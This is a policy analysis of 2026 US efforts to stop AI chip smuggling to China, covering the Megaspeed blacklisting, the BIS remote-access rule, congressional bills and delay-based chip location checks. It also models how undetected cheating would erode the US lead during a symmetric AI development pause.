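The Megaspeed investigation suggests that staffing is only part of the problem. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), a news digest. In June 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed the chief executive. The department blacklisted the company 17 months later.

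*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a study of US technology controls by the research firm Rhodium Group, summarises news reports about the delay. Commerce reportedly paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, then held up the blacklisting for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act. It acted only after a scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive. If these reports are accurate, more inspectors would have made little difference, because the government had already found a suspect and sent inspectors.

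### The interim final rule of November 2026

BIS published its new rule on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule takes effect at once, and the agency may revise it after reading public comments, which in this case are due by 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

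The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer is. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Singaporean shell company can therefore no longer buy chips for use in Singapore without a government review. Aivres would need a licence to supply such a company, but could still buy the chips in the United States without one.

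BIS limits remote access through licences for the chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that AI chips will go to a foreign data centre that rents a "significant" amount of compute to companies that have their headquarters or parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers after it has received its chips, its owner or operator must get the licence. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

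"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832:

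12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

At Epoch AI's conversion rate, the limit is about 300 B200s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan are about 50 times the limit, and the 2,300 Blackwells that INF Tech used in Indonesia are nearly eight times the limit. A customer could rent 750 H100s without triggering the requirement. That is enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months, but far too few to train a model at the 2026 frontier.

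The limit covers the combined capacity of "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as a single system. A Chinese developer might stay below it by renting small amounts at several separate sites, but connecting those sites for one large training run could cause their capacity to be counted together. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, so Chinese shopping and social media companies can keep renting chips for that purpose. A regulator could not be sure that a customer was using the exemption honestly without knowing what software it was running.

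The foundry provisions cover chips made abroad to a Chinese company's design. Under earlier rules, a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) had to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless the designer was on an approved list or the foundry could show otherwise. The new rule gives foundries fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the designer or its parent is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. It applies the same limits to companies that package and test chips. McGuire writes that this restores Biden-era restrictions that the government had not fully enforced, and that it should stop Chinese shell companies from ordering AI chips from TSMC and Samsung. Nearly three million Huawei dies came from TSMC in 2023 and 2024, more than enough to matter in a pause.

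BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. This could encourage foreign governments to investigate companies on their own territory, which American officers cannot do without permission. But the rule barely addresses chips already in China. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data centre projects contestable, so companies may challenge BIS if it tries to punish them for old rental deals.

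### Megaspeed on the Entity List

On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. The others are MSFusion and Speedmatrix in Malaysia, Apex Enterprise Solutions and Swiftdata in Singapore, and Megaspeed's companies in Thailand and Indonesia. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule, says that sellers now need a licence to send these companies anything subject to US export rules, and that BIS will presume it should refuse applications.

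The rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but does not say that any of them diverted chips. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and from the Treasury where appropriate, make these decisions and can act on a risk without proving a crime. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

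Malaysia reacted within a day. Faisal (2026) reported in *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* that the country's investment agency would advise every data centre operator there not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. If operators follow that advice, the companies will have trouble using the chips they already own in Malaysia, as well as buying more. That could also give the companies a reason to move the chips elsewhere, so inspectors would ideally record each chip's location before operators ask the companies to leave.

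The Entity List names particular companies, so their owners have long been able to get around it by setting up new ones. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). Even if it were in force, the ownership test would miss a shell company whose real owner doesn't appear in its records.

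### The bills in Congress

A president can easily reverse a BIS rule, as Trump did with the restrictions on the H20. Some members of Congress want to put chip controls into law. They are using the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

In July, lawmakers were already moving to add three export control measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Lawmakers and campaigners said the Nvidia scandal then made chip controls more likely to pass (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*). By 12 November, when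 House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus, members were pressing for at least four bills (The Korea Times, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*).

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, agreed to attach three bills to the defence package. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Both chambers still had to vote on the package, and its final text had not appeared by 4 December.

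| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress more power over AI chip exports | One of the three bills in the defence package |
| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, including a ban on exports to China of ASML's immersion deep-ultraviolet machines | Expected to pass by the end of the year |
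| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS regulate the remote use of controlled chips directly | Passed by the House in January 2026; not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling | Under discussion for the defence bill in November; not yet law |

The AI Overwatch Act would have little direct effect on smuggling, because Blackwell sales to China already need licences that the government does not grant. It would mainly stop a president from allowing those sales. The MATCH Act deals with China's own chip factories, which could supply a secret project even if smuggling stopped. ASML's immersion machines are the most advanced chipmaking tools China can still buy.

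The Remote Access Security Act would give the November limits a firmer legal basis. US export law covers goods, software and technology, and BIS has traditionally not treated renting a computer over the internet as an export. The new rule gets around this by controlling the chips on their way to the data centre. Under the act, BIS could require a licence for the rental itself, including at data centres that bought their chips long ago and at those in the United States, where there is no export to control.

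### Four further proposals

A proposal that the government has not adopted is more promising if it would have interrupted the Megaspeed or Super Micro case before most of the chips moved.

Paid whistleblowers would probably have helped most against the alleged Super Micro scheme. Somebody had to obtain thousands of replica servers, put them in a warehouse and repack the real ones in unmarked boxes, so warehouse staff and contractors may have seen enough to be suspicious. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. If BIS imposed the maximum fine on the $510 million worth of shipments, the reward would be:

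$510 million × 2 × 10 to 30 per cent = $102 million to $306 million

Most warehouse workers would be interested in a reward that large. The actual reward would probably be much smaller, because BIS seldom imposes the maximum fine and an insolvent shell company may pay nothing. A reward paid only out of fines also offers little to someone whose information stops a shipment before anyone can be fined. A fund that paid a fixed sum for each recovered chip would avoid both problems.

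Independent export auditors might have stopped Megaspeed at the start. An auditor who looked at its accounts in November 2023 would have found that a company about to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips had $5.7 million in cash, no customers and an owner that had existed for four days. Nvidia could have seen this too, but it stood to make money from the sales. Auditors would be more independent if BIS chose them and their fees came from a common fund that sellers paid into, so that no seller could reward a lenient auditor.

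Auditors would have had more trouble detecting the replica servers in the Super Micro case, which allegedly deceived the company's own auditors. They would have needed to switch on a random sample of servers and check the serial numbers. They could also have asked, at almost no cost and without visiting the warehouse, where the buyer planned to plug in equipment that needed over 100 megawatts, a large part of Thailand's data centre capacity.

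Under resale reporting, anyone who bought controlled chips and passed them on would have to tell BIS who received them. BIS would have seen that other customers were supplying Megaspeed, which it was already investigating, after Nvidia stopped selling to it, and could have told them to stop. Smugglers would lie, and the buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly claimed to have kept its servers. But inspectors could visit the address in a false report, and prosecutors could charge the false report as another offence. The records would also help trace the chips, which anyone counting China's undeclared stock before a pause would need to do.

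Hiring more officers is the easiest measure to adopt. Even if each cost $1 million a year, 20 more would cost less than 1 per cent of the value of the Super Micro purchases. But it is hard to name a case they would have solved, since officials visited both Megaspeed and the warehouse with the replicas. Earlier inspections might have helped. The alleged shipments took place in April and May 2025, and the replicas fooled Super Micro's auditors in August and a government inspector later. An officer who arrived in May, before the replicas were ready, might have found an empty warehouse.

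None of these measures would have fixed the delay between inspecting Megaspeed and blacklisting it. A deadline might, such as requiring BIS to either clear a company or stop its purchases within 90 days of a failed inspection. Congress could require BIS to report every missed deadline, which would make it harder for a company's lawyers to have an investigation quietly paused.

### Halted shipments and new routes

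The November measures had effects within weeks. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries in the rule, according to a Chosun Biz report that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Nanos and colleagues add that lenders have frozen financing for affected projects, and that some operators who had signed up Chinese customers are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia hardware.

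These are signs that companies take the rule seriously, but they are not yet evidence that smuggling has fallen. The halt affects honest buyers as well as smugglers, and deliveries will resume as BIS grants licences. The chips that operators are trying to sell also need watching, since smugglers would want to buy them.

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise American computing power in 2027 from 6 times China's to 12 times. By 2030 it would be 17 times China's if China's chip industry grew slowly, but only 5 times if it grew quickly. The model combines three policies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of stopping smugglers. The estimates do suggest that enforcement would give the United States a few years in which Chinese chip production matters less. However, Rhodium Group thinks a muddled compromise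 is more likely than strict enforcement.

The usual objection is that smugglers will change their routes, and there is some evidence for it. Megaspeed nominally became a Singaporean company within weeks of a rule against selling to Chinese companies abroad, and it found other suppliers when Nvidia stopped selling to it. Goods can also pass through countries outside the five, and BIS will generally add a country only after seeing evidence of diversion there.

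Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of restricted chips reaching China is re-export from the United States. They give no public figures, and much of their evidence is private. If they are right, licences for Southeast Asia will leave the main route open, and the government should start by requiring a licence, or at least a report, when a Chinese-owned company buys AI chips in the United States.

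New routes still take time and money to set up. A scheme on the scale of Super Micro's needs a buyer that can order billions of dollars' worth of servers without arousing suspicion, and few sellers can fill such orders. Black market prices would show how much difference the rules make. If the premium that Chinese buyers pay over the manufacturer's price rises sharply in 2027 while demand is steady, the new routes are probably carrying fewer chips than the old ones. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought in about 40,000 H100e a month in 2025, enough to equip the hypothetical 50,000-chip project every five or six weeks. Even a partial reduction would therefore leave fewer chips for inspectors to find.

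## Checking where a chip is after it has been sold

BIS has too few officers to visit every foreign data centre that buys American AI chips, and in the Super Micro case replica servers allegedly fooled an inspector on site. Location verification means any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. Much of the current interest is in a method that needs no visit, in which a computer tests over the internet whether a chip is nearby.

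### How a delay limits the distance

Each advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key that no other chip has. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and returns. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

Without the signature, a smuggler could send the chip to China and leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to reply in its place. The challenge is different each time, so nobody can record the right answer in advance.

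The delay shows how far away the chip could be. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip delay × 200 km per millisecond

If a chip answers in 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 km of the server. Guangdong, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server:

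2 × 2,600 km ÷ 200 km per millisecond = 26 milliseconds

But the threshold has to be based on the nearest part of China, even if a smuggled chip is more likely to end up elsewhere in the country. The island of Hainan is only about 2,000 km from Singapore, which lowers the limit to 20 milliseconds. The southern tip of Yunnan is roughly 800 km from Bangkok, so a chip would have to answer a server in Bangkok within 8 milliseconds to rule out China. A cautious inspector would also allow for radio links and newer kinds of fibre, which carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, a 5-millisecond answer shows only that the chip is within 750 km of the server.

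This method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. Congested networks and indirect cable routes slow signals down, and an owner can deliberately add a delay, but nobody can make a signal travel faster than light. A response that takes 40 milliseconds could come from 4,000 km away or from the building next door. A chip in Malaysia with a poor connection and a chip in Shenzhen could produce the same reading. To prove where a chip is, an honest owner needs a landmark server close enough for the chip to respond quickly.

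Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend dense networks of landmark servers near countries with a high risk of diversion, and a central register that links each chip to a particular site. They warn that a smuggler could use private fibre to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. Private fibre can avoid the detours of the ordinary internet, but it cannot carry signals faster than the physical limit, so this works only if engineers set the threshold too loosely. A smuggler who took over a landmark server could falsify the measurement. Extracting a chip's key would be just as damaging, since the key could stay in Malaysia while the chip went to China.

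The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of developing the chip software at under $1 million. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure would buy about 400 chips at the prices in the Super Micro case. A demonstration on H100s used Google's existing cloud servers, so the network might cost less.

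### Ten ways to check a sale

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten measures they think the government or industry could introduce within about a year. Some check where chips are, while others check who bought them or what customers do with them. They call a measure "novel" if nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

| Measure | Readiness | Effectiveness | Access needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
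| Export document checks | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive | Sellers can forge papers |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive | Expensive; owners can stage a site |
| Fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | AI can fake the video |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive | Owners can stage or fake the tour |
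| Random requests to return chips | Novel | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a register and trained staff |
| Delay-based location checks | Novel | High | Not invasive | Chips must be online |
| Stricter customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive | No help after the sale |
| Audits of customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive | Sellers may not report customers |
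| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive | Front companies can look plausible |
| Audits of compute supplied by cloud companies | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive | Customers can use several providers |

The authors based the ratings on judgement rather than tests. A high rating is supposed to mean that even a well-resourced group linked to a state would find a measure hard to evade. Such a rating seems generous for delay-based checks, since that group could keep its chips off the internet.

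To check documents, an auditor would pick a random sample of chips and compare their export licences with shipping records, customs filings and warehouse receipts. AI models could do much of the reading. But chips often pass from a few large distributors to many small resellers, and following every sale would require company records from several countries. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think document checks are most useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

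On-site inspections produce stronger evidence, but the inspector needs to know which chips should be there. BIS's export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many it has now. The alleged Super Micro deception also went beyond the hardware, with one defendant allegedly posing as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet and examine serial-number stickers for tampering, as well as testing the equipment. An even better check would be to have a sample of chips sign a cryptographic challenge, which a replica can't do because it has no key.

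Returning chips for inspection might work well, though it sounds cumbersome. BIS would choose chips at random by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. It could lend the owners spare chips in the meantime. Data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s found that about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year.

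A few requests would be enough to expose large-scale diversion. If an owner has diverted a share *f* of its chips and BIS asks for *k* of them, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

About 37 per cent of Megaspeed's chips were missing when Nvidia first audited the company. If all of those had been in China, ten requests would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 per cent had been missing, BIS would have needed about 300 requests for a 95 per cent chance of doing so. The owner might still fly a chip back from China before the deadline, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier, whose records would make it harder to do this undetected.

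The paper proposes using delay-based checks continuously, video when something looks wrong and physical inspections for the riskiest cases. This combination would suit BIS's limited staff. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 financial year, nearly double the 2026 figure, but according to the paper even that would not close the gap in resources.

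### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has software that can estimate a chip's location by measuring the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. As of December 2025, Nvidia had shown the software to customers privately but had not released it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). An Nvidia official said it could locate a chip about as well as other internet services can, which is probably enough to identify a country but not a building. Nvidia presented the software mainly as a way to manage large numbers of chips and said the location feature was optional for customers, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.

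The company now calls the software Fleet Intelligence and has started to require it for some customers. In early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to register with it to become official Nvidia partners, a status Megaspeed had obtained in 2023 (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, the day before Huang's interview with the House committees, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. BIS uses the location records in its audits, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

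Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported and about half a per cent of the 20.2 million AI chips of all makes in Epoch AI's count. The new requirement for companies that rent out chips should raise the number. But a buyer like the one in the Super Micro case, which allegedly said it would use the servers itself, might not have to install the software.

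In the Megaspeed case, the software also could not have distinguished chips in a warehouse from smuggled ones, because chips in boxes cannot respond to a challenge. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, which could settle such cases if the visits are thorough.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would replace Nvidia's voluntary policy with a legal requirement. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told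 him tracking was feasible. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing.

Foster's account is plausible. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to two sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, and Nvidia has since made its software compulsory for some customers. Google has an easier job, however, because it controls the data centres its chips are in and has no reason to falsify their location.

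The committee's version of the Act would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that Commerce could choose among several mechanisms. Delay-based checks are one option, but periodic audits would also satisfy the Act. "Periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner might have time to prepare.

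Rehman also objects to the deadlines. The original bill allowed 180 days for the basic mechanism. Commerce would now have up to two years to assess better mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If Congress passed the Act with the December 2026 defence bill, which was still uncertain, stronger protections might not arrive until December 2030. Companies would have to report signs of tampering, but a register of every exported chip's location and user would be optional. Without a complete register, a government counting chips before a pause would not know which chips should respond to a location check.

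### Security, back doors, privacy and sales

Any new software in a chip could contain flaws that hackers might exploit, and the same flaw could appear in millions of chips. To reduce the damage from an attack, Avellar and Grunewald propose giving the location software only a limited connection to the rest of the chip. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia has released Fleet Intelligence as open source, so outside experts can look for mistakes. Both precautions are sensible, but neither guarantees that the code is safe.

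China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its products contain back doors, hidden means of access that the United States could use. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that Nvidia vehemently denies that they do, and that software experts think location checks are possible without weakening a chip's security.

That reply addresses the design of the location check but not Beijing's distrust of the manufacturer. A company that can update a chip's software could in principle add other functions later, whether or not the chip reports its location. China could examine the published code, but it would also need to confirm that its chips run only that code. Beijing also has a reason to encourage suspicion, since it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

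The privacy objection is easier to answer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, says that delay-based checks would reveal only a chip's approximate region, not the model it is training or the data it is processing, and that chip companies already collect far more information about their customers. This is a good defence of delay-based checks, but a full register or an on-site inspection would reveal more, including who owns the chips and how a data centre is laid out.

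Chip companies also fear losing exports. Three makers of location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, argued in a letter to Congress that reliable verification would increase sales and speed up export approvals, according to an NBC News report relayed by Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet. They acknowledged that they would benefit. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which has customers in Malaysia, was more cautious. He told Martin that the new US rules added "another hurdle" for honest buyers, but that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approved. Every sale of AI chips to Malaysia now needs a licence or an exemption, so verification could well make some sales possible if BIS rewarded it with faster approvals.

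### Checking a chip and disabling it

A location check provides information but does not stop a chip from working, even if the check returns a suspicious result or no result. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes this distinction in reply to the charge that the Act would create a "kill switch".

Newsroom America reports that Foster intends to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, verified before they could connect. If the licence also needed regular renewal and the chip stopped working without it, a smuggler could no longer evade the controls by keeping the chip offline, which is the greatest weakness of location checks.

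Requiring renewable licences would also make the back-door accusation much more reasonable, because whoever controlled the licences could shut down data centres in another country. A hacker or a technical failure might do the same. China would be unlikely to accept such a system under American control. If both governments had to approve each renewal, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing. Supporters of location checks therefore have good reason to keep the two proposals separate.

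### Offline chips and the stock already in China

Training a model doesn't require the internet, so the owner of a secret data centre can cut its connection to the landmark servers, which makes it impossible to locate the chips by measuring delays.

Diverted chips that stopped responding to location checks would still be a warning sign. Suppose that governments have registered a million chips, and that 1 per cent don't respond on any given day because they are broken, in storage or affected by a network fault. Inspectors would have 10,000 unresponsive chips to explain. If someone diverted 50,000 at once and they all stopped responding, the number would rise to about 60,000. Inspectors could use the register to see which buyers' chips were unresponsive, so they would know whom to question, but not where the chips were. Diversions of 200 or 300 chips, the size of many black market orders, would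 be much harder to notice among the chips that were offline for ordinary reasons.

A pause agreement could require owners to reconnect a chip that stops responding to location checks, or show it to an inspector, within a few days. Governments could then learn more from a chip's failure to respond, and registered chips would be less likely to disappear. But a chip in Malaysia that passed every check could still be training a model for a customer in China, because location checks don't identify who is using a chip.

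Location checks do even less about the chips that smugglers have already delivered. Their owners have no reason to install tracking software or connect to an American server. The Act would apply when a company exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would not cover these chips. If Commerce took the full year to write its rules and smuggling continued at Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025, another 480,000 H100e would reach China before the requirement began. The system would not cover Chinese-made chips either.

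Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Avellar and Grunewald note that in the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear abilities. Chip inspectors would likewise have to combine location checks with intelligence about undeclared sites.

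If China declared its smuggled chips under an agreement, location checks could help keep track of them. The H100 demonstration suggests that at least some older chips could support these checks after a software update. The two governments would first have to agree on who runs the landmark servers. China would object to servers controlled by Nvidia, and the United States could not trust measurements from servers controlled by China alone. Both would therefore need a way to confirm that nobody had tampered with the servers.

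## What smuggling does to the case for a symmetric pause

A secret site could stay hidden for years, so the United States would have to enter a symmetric pause without knowing whether China was cheating. The danger depends on how much of its lead the United States could lose before anyone noticed any cheating.

### A simple model

The following model is illustrative. Suppose that the United States has a lead of *L* months when both countries agree to pause for *T* months. American companies stop, but a secret Chinese project keeps advancing at a fraction *s* of the normal speed. At the end of the pause:

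remaining lead = *L* − *sT*

If the United States finds the project and puts an end to its advantage after *D* months, the loss is smaller:

remaining lead = *L* − *sD*

A negative result means China is ahead. The United States could respond by getting China to shut the site or by letting American companies resume training. In either case, *D* includes the time it takes to find the site, argue about the evidence, and restart work.

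The secret project would be slower than a normal developer because its stock of chips would hardly grow. CSIS's figures, a 4.6-fold annual increase in computing resources and a threefold gain from better algorithms, multiply to almost 14-fold progress a year. A project that managed the threefold gain with no new chips would advance at this fraction of normal speed:

*s* = log 3 ÷ log 13.8 ≈ 0.42

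If its algorithms improved half as fast, *s* would be about 0.21. Values of 0.25 and 0.5 therefore cover a reasonable range. They also fit the earlier estimates of how long the two hypothetical sites would take to match the best American model. If the lead is eight months, a site that catches up in 22 months has an *s* of 0.36, and one that takes 30 months has an *s* of 0.27.

### How large the American lead is

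Current estimates of *L* range from about three to eight months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI tested the models on nine sets of tasks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, then estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty. DeepSeek V4's ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. The best American model in the test, GPT-5.5, had about 12 times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task.

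The lower figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), which covers models that anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the best of these was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1, a public American model, had reached the same score on a combined index of tests 93 days earlier.

The choice of tests could explain the whole difference. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 was level with American models released about two months before it, so the same model can look either two or eight months behind. In CAISI's results, V4 scored 97 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, against 100 per cent for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent against 78. Developers can't tune a model to a test they have never seen, and a test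 on which every good model scores close to full marks hides any gap between them. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* notes that the standard tests of 2023 included simple multiple-choice questions, which would be of little use for comparing frontier models now.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is also about six months newer than DeepSeek V4, so Chinese developers may really have narrowed the gap. CAISI's evaluation came out too early to include Kimi K3.1 Pro.

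Raschka's figure also depends on when it is measured, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the model on 4 November. He compares open models with closed ones, which is only partly a comparison between countries. Amazon's Ergo, the best open American model, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates fall between the two. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of tasks they can complete, and cites an Epoch AI average of about four months. In the same task-length data, the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If that continued, the gap would close in less than a year without any pause.

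None of these figures directly measures how good the models are at AI research, which is probably the ability that matters most to a secret project. Eight months is best treated as a favourable case for the United States, and three months as an unfavourable one.

### What a broken pause would cost

The table shows the American lead, in months, after a 12-month pause. In the model, both countries advance at the same speed when there is no pause.

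| Case | Lead if *L* = 8 | Lead if *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 8 | 3 |
| Symmetric pause, kept by both | 8 | 3 |
| Symmetric pause, China cheats at *s* = 0.25 | 5 | 0 |
| Symmetric pause, China cheats at *s* = 0.5 | 2 | −3 |
| Cheating at *s* = 0.25, stopped after 6 months | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Cheating at *s* = 0.5, stopped after 6 months | 5 | 0 |
| Unilateral pause by the United States | −4 | −9 |

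If the United States and China both keep to a year-long symmetric pause, the American lead doesn't change and researchers get a year to work on safety. If China cheats, American researchers still get the year, but the United States loses three or six months of its lead, compared with twelve in a unilateral pause. Smuggling therefore makes a symmetric pause less attractive, though still much better than pausing alone.

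If China secretly broke a mutual pause, the US government could overestimate its remaining lead. It might believe it was still eight months ahead when it was only two months ahead, and agree to extend the pause on that basis. A unilateral pause lacks this danger, because a country that stops alone knows its lead is shrinking and can resume when that lead runs low.

Over 12 months, the size of the lead matters more than the speed of the cheat. Replacing CAISI's eight months with Raschka's three lowers every result by five months, while doubling *s* from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the result by three. The speed becomes more important in pauses longer than 20 months. The lead runs out after *L* ÷ *s* months:

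| | *s* = 0.25 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *L* = 8 | 32 months | 16 months |
| *L* = 3 | 12 months | 6 months |

These are also the deadlines for finding and stopping a secret project. If discovery took two to three years, as it did for the public with Iran's Fordow plant, it would come too late to affect a 12-month pause, but it could matter in a longer one. In a five-year pause with an eight-month lead and *s* of 0.25, undetected cheating would put China seven months ahead by the end. If the United States stopped the project after two years, it would still lead by two months. At *s* of 0.5, China would already have overtaken it by then.

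On these numbers, a government that wanted to be sure of staying ahead could accept a one-year pause if it trusted CAISI's estimate. If it trusted Raschka's, it would need either a shorter pause or confidence that it could find a fast cheat within six months.

### What the model leaves out

If Chinese spies copied the best American model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the lead, *L*, would immediately fall to about zero, however few chips the secret project had. A stolen model normally goes out of date within months, but during a pause it would still be among the best in the world years later, so American companies would need better security in a pause than they do in a race.

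Published research would also help a secret project. The model assumes such a project has to find most of its own improvements, but if universities and companies kept publishing better training methods, the project could use those. This is one reason the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans such research. If AI agents at the hidden site could do much of the research instead, *s* might start low and rise during the pause.

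American companies could also be further ahead than the estimates suggest, because both CAISI and Raschka compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. But Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so adding a few months to *L* wouldn't reliably correct the estimate.

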